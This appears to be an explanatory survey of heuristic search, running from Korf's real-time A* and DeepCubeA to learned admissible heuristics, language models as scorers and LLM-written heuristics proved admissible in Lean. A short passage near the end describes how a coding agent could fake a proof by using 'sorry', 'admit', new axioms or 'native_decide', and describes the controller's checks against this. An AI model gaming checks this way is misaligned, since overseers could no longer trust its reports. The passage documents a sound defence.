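More lookahead helps on average. In a follow-up paper a year later, Korf ran his method on 1,000 random puzzles of each size, using Manhattan distance as the estimate.

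| Puzzle | Lookahead (moves) | Nodes per move | Average solution (moves) | Average shortest solution (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 10 | 92 | 42 | 21 |
| Fifteen-puzzle | 22 | 2,622 | 106 | 53 |
| Twenty-four puzzle | 25 | 4,057 | about 400 | about 100 (estimated) |

For the fifteen-puzzle, this comes to roughly 280,000 nodes per solution. In tests by Felner and colleagues, IDA* with the same estimate needed about 400 million nodes, so accepting a solution twice as long reduced the search by a factor of more than a thousand. The solutions to the twenty-four puzzle were the first that anyone had reported finding with heuristic search.

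Lookahead alone can send a program back and forth between two nodes forever. Korf's Real-Time A* prevents this by storing, for each node it leaves, the second-best score among the moves there, which estimates the cost of going back and taking another route. Each trip around a loop raises the lowest stored value in the loop, so eventually some exit has a lower score and the program leaves. Korf proved that the algorithm always reaches a goal if the graph is finite, all costs are positive, all estimates are finite and a goal is reachable from every node. The last condition excludes one-way steps into dead ends. A robot that drives off a ledge cannot use its stored values to get back, and a language model that writes its chain of thought one step at a time has similar trouble recovering from an early mistake.

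Moving towards the lowest f isn't always the best decision either. In an example from Ruml, an agent can go to B₁ at a cost of 0.49 or to B₂ at 0.51. From B₁, two roads lead on at costs of 0.30 and 0.50, and from B₂, two roads lead on at 0.35 each. Each of these four roads leads to two final roads, whose costs are random numbers between 0 and 1 that the agent sees only after its first move. With h = 0, the lowest f is 0.79 through B₁ and 0.86 through B₂. But B₂ gives the agent four equally good chances of a low total cost, while at B₁ two of the four final roads come after the 0.50 road. The expected total cost is about 1.066 through B₁ and 1.060 through B₂, so the agent should go to B₂.

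Korf also described a version for agents that solve many problems with the same goals. It stores the best score at each node instead of the second best and keeps the stored values from one problem to the next. If the initial estimates are admissible and the program breaks ties at random, the values along every optimal path from the starting nodes eventually converge to h*.

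## Taking costs and estimates from a trained model

Korf's learning agents stored a value for every node they left. This works only if a program keeps returning to the same nodes, and Rubik's Cube has far too many positions for that. A neural network can replace the table of stored values because it has a fixed size and returns an estimate for any position, including positions that were not in its training data. However, there is no proof that its estimates are admissible.

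### Training a network to output h

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, built a solver called DeepCubeA this way. The program scrambles a solved cube with a random number of moves and computes a target for the resulting position. The target is 1 plus the network's current lowest estimate for any position one move away, with the solved cube counted as 0. Training then reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the target. At first the targets are accurate only next to the solved cube, and accurate values spread outwards as training continues.

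DeepCubeA uses its trained network in a version of weighted A*. According to *A\* Search Without Expansions* (Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues, 2021), the program scores each node as 0.6g + h, which gives the same ranking as g + 1.67h, and expands 10,000 nodes at a time so that graphics processors can compute their estimates together.

DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes, 60.3 per cent of them by a shortest solution. Another 36.4 per cent of the solutions were two moves too long, and 3.3 per cent were four too long. The excess is always even because every quarter turn is an odd permutation of the corners, so the solutions of a given cube all have odd lengths or all have even lengths. On the twenty-four puzzle, DeepCubeA found a shortest solution 97 per cent of the time and took 19 seconds on average, while a solver that uses pattern databases and guarantees a shortest solution took 4,240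 seconds.

DeepCubeA has no such guarantee. Its training loss, squared error, penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, so training does not push the network towards admissible values.

Running a network at every generated node is also slow when each node has many successors. Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues trained a network that outputs a value for every move at once, so the program runs it once per node instead of once per successor. They tested it on a cube where any sequence of up to three turns counts as one move, which gives 1,884 moves. The projected training time fell from 347 days to 2.7 days, and the search ran up to 129 times faster with the same lowest average solution cost.

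### A loss function that prefers low estimates

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Search with Neural Networks*, showed how to learn an admissible heuristic from an existing one. Ehsan Futuhi and Nathan Sturtevant applied this approach to Rubik's Cube in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**. Their networks learn to reproduce pattern databases, whose values are admissible, and each network is much smaller than its database. If a network's estimates never exceed the database's values, they are admissible too.

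The networks do not output a single number. For each possible distance k, a network outputs a probability p(k), and the most probable distance becomes the estimate. The usual loss for such a network is cross-entropy, −log p(d), where d is the correct value from the table. Futuhi and Sturtevant replaced it with a loss they call cross-entropy admissibility:

−log [ Σ (k/d)^β × p(k), for k from 1 to d ] − η × log p(d)

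Probability on distances above d adds nothing to the sum, and probability on a distance k below d counts for less the further k is from d. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy with a small weight η, and it pushes the network's prediction towards the exact value.

Suppose the correct distance is 8 and two networks each give it a probability of 0.6. One puts the remaining 0.4 on 9 and the other puts it on 7. Cross-entropy is 0.51 for both. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the new loss is 0.52 for the first network and 0.06 for the second, because the loss counts 7/8 of the probability on 7 as correct, for a total of 0.6 + 0.4 × 7/8 = 0.95. A smaller β penalizes low estimates less, which makes overestimates rarer and the heuristic weaker. Futuhi and Sturtevant start with high values of β and η and lower both whenever training stalls.

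They compared networks trained on the two losses, along with a conventional compressed table of the same size, which groups entries and stores the lowest value in each group. The results table gives the average estimate and, for the networks, the number of overestimates per million entries.

| Pattern database | Full table: average | New loss: average | New loss: too high, per million | Cross-entropy: average | Cross-entropy: too high, per million | Compressed table: average |
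|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 8.76 | 0.3 | 8.76 | 2,000 | 6.84 |
| 7 edges | 8.51 | 7.45 | 20 | 8.44 | 14,000 | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 6.92 | 90 | 7.46 | 90,000 | 6.68 |
| 6 edges, stored as the difference from a 4-edge table | 1.90 | 1.31 | 3 | 1.89 | 150,000 | 1.05 |

Futuhi and Sturtevant put the overestimation rate at around one in a million, but only the first and last rows are close to that. The edge tables are harder to learn without overestimating. For example, nearly 87 per cent of the entries in the six-edge table are 7 or 8, so a network that is biased towards those two values overestimates wherever the correct value is lower. Storing only the difference from a smaller table spreads the values more evenly and cuts the overestimation rate by a factor of 30.

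The corner network is the strongest result. It takes up 1.9 MB instead of 44 MB and has the same average value as the full table. A search using it generated fewer than half as many nodes as one using the compressed table. The network overestimates about 0.3 positions per million, or 26 of the 88 million corner positions. A designer could find these by running the network on every entry, then store their correct values in a short list. This would make the heuristic admissible, as long as the network always returns the same output for the same position. Even the seven-edge network would need a list of only about 10,000 entries.

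### How a rare error can still lengthen a solution

Without such a list, A* is no longer guaranteed to find a shortest solution. Searches reach some positions much more often than others, so a low rate doesn't make a longer solution unlikely.

Suppose the corner network is correct everywhere except at one position, a single twist from solved, where it outputs 3 instead of 1. Its overestimation rate is then about one in 88 million. For a cube whose only shortest solution passes through that position, the last node before the goal has f = C* + 2 instead of C*. If the cube also has a solution that is one twist longer and ends with a different twist, every node on that path has an f of at most C* + 1, so A* returns the longer solution. Because every solution ends with one of 18 twists, this single error could affect a sizeable share of all cubes.

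Futuhi and Sturtevant also study how well results on training problems predict results on new ones. For each problem, they take the largest overestimate along a cheapest path, which limits how far the solution's cost can exceed the minimum. They prove that, with high probability, the average of this quantity over all problems is at most its average over N training problems plus a term that grows with √(n/N), where n is the number of positions, ignoring logarithmic factors. In an experiment with the corner database, the gap between the two averages shrank at about the predicted rate.

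For the whole cube, n is so large that the bound would be informative only with an impossibly large training set. For other measures, such as the number of expansions, Futuhi and Sturtevant replace n with the number of entries in the pattern database, or with a quantity that depends mainly on the network's number of weights and layers. These bounds are far smaller, but they all concern averages. With an average excess of 0.001 moves, one cube in a thousand could still get a solution one move too long.

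### Measuring the rate, size and sign of the errors

Tests should record the signed difference h − h* at each position, because a network that is always one move too low has the same average absolute error as one that is always one move too high, but only the first is admissible. Three numbers describe the heuristic: the share of positions where the difference is positive, the largest positive difference (which limits the excess cost), and the average value of h. The average shows how much guidance the heuristic gives, but overestimates also raise it, so it is a fair comparison only between heuristics that overestimate at similar rates. In the seven-edge rows, the cross-entropy network has the higher average partly because it overestimates so often.

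On a small puzzle, a program can compute h* for every position by searching backwards from the goal. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (Sahay, 2026) did this for a three-by-three game of Lights Out, where pressing a light also switches its neighbours. A network trained with squared error overestimated h* at 13.5 per cent of the 512 positions. A second network, trained with the penalty for high outputs multiplied by 100 and with slightly lower targets, never overestimated it.

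Sahay also reports that the squared-error network made no overestimates on a sample of 10,000 scrambled positions from the same game. A sample that large should include nearly all 512 positions, so this result is hard to reconcile with the full count, which is more reliable.

Larger puzzles need a substitute for h*, and it matters whether the substitute is above or below h*. A pattern database never exceeds h*, so a network that never exceeds the database is admissible. The number of moves used to scramble a puzzle can exceed h*, because some of the moves may cancel out. If ten random moves leave a puzzle four moves from solved and the network outputs 8, the estimate is 4 too high, but a test against the number of scrambling moves misses the error because 8 is less than 10.

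Sahay uses this second test to correct the network. The program finds the largest amount by which any output exceeds the number of scrambling moves and subtracts it from every estimate. Sahay describes the correction as conservative, but it can only be too small, for the reason just given. With true distances the method would work, but A* would have to search longer before it could select a goal. It would still expand the other nodes in the same order, because the same number is subtracted at every node except the goal. The subtraction also leaves the differences between neighbouring nodes unchanged, so it cannot make an inconsistent estimate consistent.

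A sample can also miss errors. If a test of 10,000 random positions finds no overestimates, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For the two-by-two-by-two Rubik's Cube, which has 3.7 million positions, that would mean about 1,100 overestimates. *Obtaining Approximately Admissible Heuristic Functions through Deep Reinforcement Learning and A\* Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) reports a corrected network for the fifteen- and twenty-four puzzles that was admissible in more than 99.99 per cent of cases and led to a shortest path in every test. This is strong evidence about typical puzzles, but it doesn't guarantee that A* with this network will always find a shortest path.

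### Language models as scorers

A network like DeepCubeA's learns one puzzle, whereas a language model already has some knowledge of many tasks. Several groups have therefore used language models to supply the scores in an A*-style search. In most of these systems, a node is a question together with the steps written so far, and expanding it means asking the model for several possible next steps. Each node contains its whole history, so only one path leads to it and the search never has to reopen it.

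*LLM-A\** (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) stays closest to the original algorithm. It searches for routes on a map, and g is the length of the path so far. A language model reads a description of the map and proposes waypoints. The estimate is the straight-line distance to the goal plus the straight-line distance to the next waypoint, which draws the search along the suggested route. Because it adds the two distances, the estimate is often too high. On open ground, a node 10 km from the goal with a waypoint 4 km ahead on the direct line gets an estimate of 14 km.

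Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had to invent the costs as well as the estimate for *ToolChain\**, which plans sequences of calls to software tools. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, which is lower if the plan so far resembles one in a memory of past successes and if the model often proposes the same step when sampled repeatedly. The sum of these costs is g. The estimate h combines how far through the remembered plans the current step usually occurs with how much of a full plan, generated by the model, is already complete.

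Suppose the memory contains the ideal four-step plan and the search has completed the plan's first two steps. Every step that follows the remembered plan costs 0, so the true remaining cost is 0. But the search is halfway through both the remembered and the imagined plan, so h is 0.5, which overestimates that cost. Steps that cost nothing also violate the requirement that every arc cost at least some fixed positive amount.

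Even with a perfect estimate, this search would only find the plan that most resembles earlier plans, which may not be correct, so ToolChain* has to be judged by its results. On four kinds of tool-use task, it succeeded more often on average than a rival tree search using the same models, by 68.5 to 64.8 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 74.7 to 72.1 per cent with GPT-4.

*Q\** (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to mathematics and programming questions. Its search looks for the highest score instead of the lowest, so an estimate is safe if it is never too low. For grade-school mathematics, g is the lowest score that a separate model gives to any step so far. For competition mathematics, g is 0, which makes the method a greedy search like the Graph Traverser. The estimate h is a trained network's prediction of whether the partial solution can still lead to a correct answer.

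Wang and colleagues state the admissibility condition for A*, which here requires that the estimate never be too low, but their training method can produce estimates that violate it. The network learns from sampled completions of partial solutions. A partial solution is labeled 1 if any sampled completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. If a correct completion exists but the sample misses it, the label is wrongly 0, which pushes the estimate too low. The search also considers only the model's top six candidates for each next step, so it cannot find a solution that requires a lower-ranked one.

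### Which nodes a language model should learn from

A language model can also learn to output h directly, as DeepCubeA's network does. Training takes a lot of computation, so Gupta and Li (2024) studied which nodes are the most useful training examples in *A Training Data Recipe to Accelerate A\* Search with Large Language Models*. Their models learn to predict how far a quick estimate, such as the Manhattan distance, falls short of h*.

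They first tested, without a language model, where in the search A* most needs accurate estimates. On mazes, they computed h* and added random errors to it in two thirds of the search, leaving the remaining third exact. They then divided the number of nodes expanded with Manhattan distance by the number expanded with the altered estimates. When the errors had a standard deviation of 4, the average ratio was 1.08 with the first third exact, 1.16 with the middle third exact and 1.54 with the last third exact. Accuracy near the goal therefore saved the most searching, but about 46 per cent of the paths were shortest in all three cases.

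Gupta and Li then trained small language models on nodes from different parts of solved problems, with training sets of equal size. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the average ratio was 0.67 for a model trained only on the first third of each solution and 3.03 for one trained only on the last third. A mixture of all three parts reached 8.38. Leaving the last third out of the mixture cut this to 2.84, while leaving out the middle third raised it to 9.74. Models need examples near the goal most, but also some harder ones.

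They therefore pick nodes from a solution with probability proportional to r^(−1/τ), where r is the number of steps left and τ is an adjustable parameter. With τ = 2, a node one step from the goal is ten times as likely to be chosen for the training set as a node a hundred steps away. Compared with uniform sampling, this improved the ratio by 4.4 per cent on mazes, 5.7 per cent on sliding tiles and 12.5 per cent on Sokoban.

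This makes the search faster only if running the model takes less time than it saves. On the harder Sokoban problems, the search ran almost six times faster than one without a language model. On mazes, it took roughly 200 times as long, because the quick estimate had already removed most of the unnecessary searching. The models were trained with squared error, so their estimates are not admissible, and only 77 per cent of the solutions to the harder Sokoban problems were the shortest possible. Gupta and Li used models with at most 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so we can infer little from these results about the speed of larger models.

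Later work often uses no numerical estimate. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) has a language model choose the next action in a simulated household. The program splits the possible actions into lists of up to 100. The model picks one action from each list, then chooses one of those picks, and the program carries it out. On ten tasks, such as microwaving salmon, this succeeded 41 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent when the model first wrote a rough plan as a guide. An earlier system had reached 47 per cent. The program has no open list, so it cannot go back to an action it passed over.

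In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that accurate estimates are still hard to design for open-ended reasoning. They focus mostly on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a partial solution from sampled completions instead of a designed estimate. They report that tree search works best where a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics and code. Another approach is to have the language model write the heuristic as a program.

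### Probabilities as step costs

Wang and colleagues mention that a step's score could be the model's own confidence in it. A language model already gives every possible next word a probability, and the probability of a text is the product of its words' probabilities. If a word with probability p costs −log p, the costs add up along a text, and the most probable text has the lowest total. A probability is never above 1, so no cost is negative and h = 0 is admissible. Dijkstra's algorithm is therefore guaranteed to find the most probable text.

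Suppose a model has to write two words. The first word can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The most likely second word has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B.

| Text | Probability | Cost of first word | Cost of second word | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then its best continuation | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| B, then its best continuation | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 1.02 |

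A program that always takes the most probable next word starts with A and ends with the text of probability 0.30. The exact search expands the start and then A, which puts A's best continuation on the open list at a cost of 1.20. B is still open at 0.92, so the search expands it next and finds a complete text at 1.02, which has a probability of 0.36. It selects that text and stops.

The search needs three expansions here, but the number grows quickly with the length of the text. The probabilities of all texts of a given length add up to at most 1, so if the best text has probability P, at most 1/P partial texts of each length can be at least as probable. For a text of 30 words with an average probability of 0.8 each, P is about 0.0012, so if texts are limited to 30 words, the search makes at most about 24,000 expansions. For 300 words, the same calculation gives an upper bound of more than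 10³¹.

The most probable text can also be a poor one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used exact search to find a machine translation model's most probable translation of each sentence in a standard English-German test set. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was empty. Beam search, the usual method, keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each length. Even when it kept 100, it missed the most probable translation for most sentences.

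The empty text can win because every additional word multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. A good 30-word translation might have a probability of 0.0012, which is lower than that of the empty text if the model gives a probability of 0.002 to stopping immediately. Stahlberg and Byrne confirmed this bias towards short texts by setting a minimum length. They concluded that such systems depended on beam search making the right number of mistakes. The exact search found the lowest-cost text, as guaranteed, but the costs did not measure translation quality.

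### Levin tree search

Probabilities can be more useful for deciding where to search than for judging the result. In many puzzles, a program can recognise a solution, and a trained policy can suggest where to look for one. A policy is a model that gives a probability to each possible move. Orseau, Lelis and colleagues developed a method for this in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search with Guarantees* (2018), which they call Levin tree search after the computer scientist Leonid Levin.

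The search always expands the open node with the smallest value of d/π, where d is the number of nodes on the path from the start, counting both ends, and π is the product of the probabilities along that path. If the goal it reaches has the value M, the search selects at most M nodes in total:

1. Along any path, d rises and π never rises, so d/π always increases. Every node that the search selects before the goal therefore has a value of at most M.
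2. Consider the selected nodes after which the search went no further. Each has d ≤ M × π.
3. None of these end nodes lies beyond another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Their values of d therefore add up to at most M.
4. Every selected node lies on the path to at least one end node, so there are at most M selected nodes.

A solution of ten moves has 11 nodes. If the policy gives each move a probability of 0.9, π is 0.35 and the search selects at most 31 nodes. With a probability of 0.5 for each move, the bound is 11,264 nodes. This bound can be loose, since a tree with two moves at every node has only 2,047 nodes within ten moves of the start.

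Multiplying by d also prevents a failure of the exact search, which can follow an endless text forever. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/4 to a complete one-word answer and 3/4 to the first word of an endless text, whose later words have probabilities 7/8, 15/16 and so on. The probability of the endless text never falls below 0.57, so a search for the most probable text never selects the answer. Levin tree search gives the answer a value of 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8. The value of the endless text exceeds 8 at its fourth word, so the search selects the answer after four expansions.

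The bound limits search effort but does not guarantee the shortest solution. It becomes infinite if the policy gives a probability of 0 to a move that every solution needs. A designer can avoid this by mixing in a small uniform probability. With four possible moves and a 1 per cent mixture, such a move gets a probability of 0.0025, which multiplies the bound by 400.

*Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) added an estimate, h, of the remaining distance. One version assumes that the remaining moves will be about as probable as the moves so far. If the first four moves have a combined probability of 0.4 and h is 4, it predicts a complete path of eight moves with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and scores the node at 8 ÷ 0.16 = 50.

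The two ways of using a network can be compared on Sokoban. The methods Orseau, Lelis and colleagues published in 2018 were competitive with a leading planner on 1,000 levels. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 levels, found shorter solutions than earlier policy-guided search and expanded at most a third as many nodes. However, its learned estimate gives no bound on the length of a solution or the effort of finding it.

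## Having a language model write the heuristic and prove it admissible

A neural network that estimates h has to run at every node, and on a large problem nobody can check all its outputs against h*. A language model can instead write a short program that computes h for a whole family of problems. An ordinary planner can then run the program millions of times without calling the model again. Because the program is a readable definition of h, someone can also try to prove that it is admissible without checking every output.

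Planning researchers call such a family a domain. The domain description lists the kinds of objects, such as floors and passengers, and the possible actions, such as moving a lift between floors or letting passengers in and out. A task adds the particular floors and passengers, a starting state and a goal.

### Choosing the best of 25 programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked a language model for 25 heuristic programs per domain. The prompt contained the domain description, the smallest and largest training tasks, and example heuristics for two other domains. They ran each program on the training tasks with greedy best-first search and kept the one that solved the most. The chosen programs written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 for a standard heuristic.

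The prompt also told the model that the heuristic didn't need to be admissible. One of the resulting programs is for Blocksworld, where an arm stacks blocks one at a time. For each misplaced block, it adds 2 × (the number of blocks above it + 1). Suppose block b is on block a, and the goal is to have a on b with b on the table. Four actions are enough: lift b, put it down, lift a, and stack it on b. The program estimates 6, with 2 for b and 4 for a, because it counts the removal of b twice, once for b itself and once as an obstacle to a.

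The overestimate grows with the height of the tower. Reversing a tower of n blocks takes 2n actions, but the formula gives 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1). For ten blocks that is 110 instead of 20, so the general bounds on A* would allow a plan of 110 actions. Greedy search, which uses the estimates only to rank states, gives no limit on plan length. On the lift domain, the generated heuristics led to longer plans than the standard heuristic did.

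Others have used the same method outside PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language in which researchers usually describe domains and tasks. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026) gave the model ordinary program code for the possible moves and the goal test, which let them include problems that are awkward to state in PDDL, such as a version of Pacman with predictable ghosts. On 360 standard tasks with numeric quantities, heuristics by GPT-4.1 solved up to 247, compared with 217 for the best single conventional heuristic and 295 for a portfolio of six, chosen for its results on the same tasks.

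Replacing greedy search with A* doesn't restore the guarantee. Bömer, Koltermann and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A* Search*, included the A* code in the prompt so that the model would write heuristics suited to it. They tested the method on warehouse sorting and on 20 × 20 sliding puzzles, which are too large for pattern databases. Some of the programs outperformed heuristics designed by human experts. However, the method selects programs by their scores on example problems, and a good score doesn't guarantee that h ≤ h* on a new problem.

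### Repairing a program with counterexamples

A score also doesn't help the model find its mistake. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) replaces the score with a property that a program can test. From the starting state, the test follows every move that lowers h. If it reaches a non-goal state where no move lowers h, it stops and sends the model that state, its estimate and the estimates of all its successors. The model then writes a new version. Pereira and colleagues call a heuristic "direct" if no such state exists. With a direct heuristic, a planner can reach a goal without an open list by hill climbing, always moving to a state with a lower h.

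In one Blocksworld task, b₁ is on b₂ and b₃ is on b₄, and the goal is to swap b₁ and b₃. The first program counted two actions for each of the two misplaced blocks, so h was 4. Lifting either block raised h to 5, because the program checked whether a block's destination was covered only after the block was lifted. Hill climbing was therefore stuck at the start. The final program detects that the two blocks obstruct each other and adds 2 at the start, so h starts at 6 and falls to 5 when either block is lifted.

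The true costs are also 6 and 5, so the first program failed the test even though it did not overestimate in either state. An estimate of 100 × h* would pass the test but be far from admissible. Directness makes a search short, but it does not affect whether the resulting plan is the shortest.

The method works well for finding plans quickly. It needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain, compared with 25 for the earlier method, and evaluating them took about 11 minutes of processor time instead of 206 hours. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs for both methods, the new method's programs solved an average of 623 of 900 test tasks with hill climbing, while the earlier method's best-of-25 programs solved 573 with greedy search. To test whether the property mattered, Pereira and colleagues ran the same repair loop but told the model only which task had failed and how many states the search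 had expanded. Those programs solved 412 tasks with hill climbing and 573 with greedy search, so the counterexamples seem to account for the gain.

The property held up on test tasks much larger than the training tasks. Only one of 2,700 test runs stopped at a state with no improving move, and the others found a plan or ran out of time. This is still evidence from examples, and even on the training tasks, a program passes if the test finds no counterexample within 30 seconds.

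### Letting the model choose only the simplification

Another option is to restrict what the model writes so that the heuristic is always admissible. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a program that reads a task and selects several small groups of facts, called patterns. The planner then calculates h by building a pattern database for each pattern, ignoring all other facts, as for a sliding puzzle. The resulting estimate is admissible whatever facts the program selects, so a bad selection only makes it weak.

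The planner then has to add up the values without counting any action twice, so it divides the cost of each action among the patterns. The first pattern gets only as much of the cost as it needs to keep its estimates unchanged, and the next pattern can use the rest. Since the shares never add up to more than the action's cost, the sum is admissible. This is more flexible than the rule for tile puzzles, where each move had to belong to a single group.

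Phung and colleagues had the model revise its program over 100 rounds in each of seven domains, scoring each version by the number of expansions and the search time on training tasks. The final programs solved 61 of 210 test tasks. The best conventional method, which lists all useful patterns of up to three facts, solved 75. The deficit comes from the lift domain, Miconic, where the programs solved 4 tasks and the conventional method solved 20. In the other six domains together, the programs solved 57 and the conventional method solved 55.

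Replacing the non-goal facts in the model's patterns with random ones reduced the total from 61 to 41, so the model's choices were better than chance. On 40 tasks that all the methods solved, the model's programs used 1,230 patterns and the conventional method used 49,157, so each state took less time to evaluate. But the model can contribute only knowledge that can be expressed as a selection of facts, and in Miconic the small patterns already captured the important interactions.

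### Writing the program together with its proof

*LeanPlan* removes this restriction. The model may write any heuristic program, provided that it also writes a proof of admissibility that a computer can check. The program and the proof are both written in Lean, so the proof applies to the same code that the planner runs.

1. A conventional program translates the domain's actions into Lean definitions. The model works with these definitions and doesn't get to choose them.
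2. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives the definitions, between 20 and 99 training tasks and a library of proofs that apply to every domain. The experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. The agent writes a heuristic, a list of assumptions about the tasks and a proof. It compiles them, runs the planner on the training tasks and revises its work. One of its tools walks through reachable states, 20,000 in the suggested command, and reports any action that breaks consistency. If there is one, no proof can exist, so this quick test can save a long and hopeless attempt.
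4. The agent stops when it judges that it can't improve the heuristic any further. A separate program, the controller, then checks the files from scratch.

The proof has to establish two statements for every task that satisfies the assumptions:

- h(s) = 0 for every reachable goal state s.
- h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) for every action a that leads from a reachable state s to a state s′.

These are goal-awareness and consistency, which together imply admissibility. The shared library contains the proof of that step. The statements cover only reachable states, which is enough because a plan that starts in a reachable state never leaves the reachable ones. The agent therefore doesn't have to consider impossible situations, such as a block in two places at once.

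Unlike a test on random positions, the proof covers every state, including those in tasks far larger than any in the training set.

### The lift heuristic

For Miconic, the agent wrote the heuristic

h = 2 × waiting + riding + floors still needed.

A waiting passenger still needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while a riding passenger only has to leave. The floors still needed are those where passengers are waiting and the destinations of all undelivered passengers. Each floor counts once, and the lift's current floor doesn't count. The lift can carry any number of passengers and reach any floor in one move.

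Suppose the lift is at floor 2, one passenger wants to go from floor 1 to floor 3, and another from floor 3 to floor 1. Two passengers are waiting and the lift needs to visit two floors, so the estimate is 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan has seven actions.

| State | Waiting | Riding | Floors still needed | h | h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, lift at floor 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 3 | 6 | 7 |
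| After moving to floor 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| After the first passenger boards | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After moving to floor 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first passenger leaves | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After the second passenger boards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After moving to floor 1 | 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| After the second passenger leaves | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The estimate starts one too low because the lift must visit floor 1 twice and the formula counts it once. On the second move, floor 3 drops off the list but floor 1 comes back onto it, so h stays at 4 although the move costs 1.

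To prove consistency, we need to show that no action lowers h by more than 1:

- A move leaves the passenger counts unchanged. It can remove only the floor where the lift arrives from the list.
- When a passenger boards, 2 × waiting falls by 2 and riding rises by 1, so the passenger terms fall by 1. The list of floors doesn't shrink, because the passenger's floor is the lift's current floor and wasn't on the list.
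- When a passenger leaves, riding falls by 1. Again, the floor in question is the current one, so the list stays the same.

When everyone is at their destination, all three terms are 0, so h is also goal-aware. The Lean proof needs much more detail, such as how each action changes the sets of passengers.

### Assumptions about the tasks

The argument relies on facts that PDDL doesn't enforce, such as each passenger having only one destination. Suppose a badly written task listed both floor 3 and floor 4 as destinations of a passenger waiting at floor 1, where the lift is. The formula would count both floors and give 2 + 2 = 4, but three actions would be enough: board, move to either floor and leave.

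The agent therefore writes each assumption as a test that the planner can run on a task's objects, starting state and goal. LeanPlan calls these tests a certificate. It runs them before each search and doesn't use the heuristic if any fails. One certificate exposed a mistake in the competition's training tasks. In a domain where robots paint floor tiles, one task described a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could have moved there. The organisers have since corrected the mistake.

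The same approach works for complicated calculations, such as the tables of distances that the planner computes before the search for some heuristics. Nobody has to prove that the program filling in a table is correct, because the planner checks the finished table for the properties used in the proof. For example, no single move may lower the distance by more than 1. If a table fails the check, the planner replaces it with zeros, which weakens the heuristic but keeps it admissible.

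### Safeguards against faked proofs

An agent might pass a check without doing the required work. Lean's `sorry` command stands in for a missing proof while a programmer works on other parts, and according to Lean's manual, the axiom behind it can prove anything. LeanPlan's controller rejects any submission that contains `sorry` or the similar `admit`, declares a new axiom, or uses `native_decide`, which trusts compiled code instead of Lean's small proof checker, the kernel. The controller then rebuilds the proofs and confirms that the final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

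A genuine proof can also be worthless, in at least three ways:

- The heuristic could be too weak. h = 0 is admissible and easy to prove so. The controller therefore compares the heuristic with Scorpion, a leading planner for shortest plans. On the training tasks, the new heuristic has to solve at least as many tasks and expand fewer states in total on those that both solve.
- The assumptions could be impossible to satisfy. A theorem about tasks that pass the certificate is trivially true if no task passes. The controller therefore requires the certificate to accept every training task.
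- The theorem could be about a different function. LeanPlan fixes the form of the theorem so that it refers to the function that A* actually calls.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends different precautions for honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, and possibly malicious ones, which try to mislead. LeanPlan's bans on specific commands are mostly a defence against malicious attempts. The agent worked in a sandbox that blocked access to the test tasks.

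Lean checks the proof, but a person still has to check that the theorem is the intended one, as Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) explain in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*. They proved in Lean that A* with an admissible heuristic is correct on finite graphs, and left a verified PDDL reader for future work. LeanPlan's PDDL reader hasn't been proved correct either, nor have its definitions of what PDDL means. Users also have to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime system.

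### Results in thirteen domains

The agent produced a heuristic with a complete proof for each of the thirteen domains. Ten came from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The other three were new and had not been published before the experiments, so the model couldn't have seen them in public training data. Each domain had 90 test tasks, and each run had a limit of 300 seconds. All actions cost 1.

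| Domain | Solved by LeanPlan | Solved by Scorpion |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 | 11 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 16 | 9 |
| Ferry (carrying cars one at a time) | 29 | 19 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic (lift) | 37 | 40 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 18 | 17 |
| Satellite (taking images) | 25 | 27 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 30 | 31 |
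| Spanner (collecting tools for a repair) | 72 | 30 |
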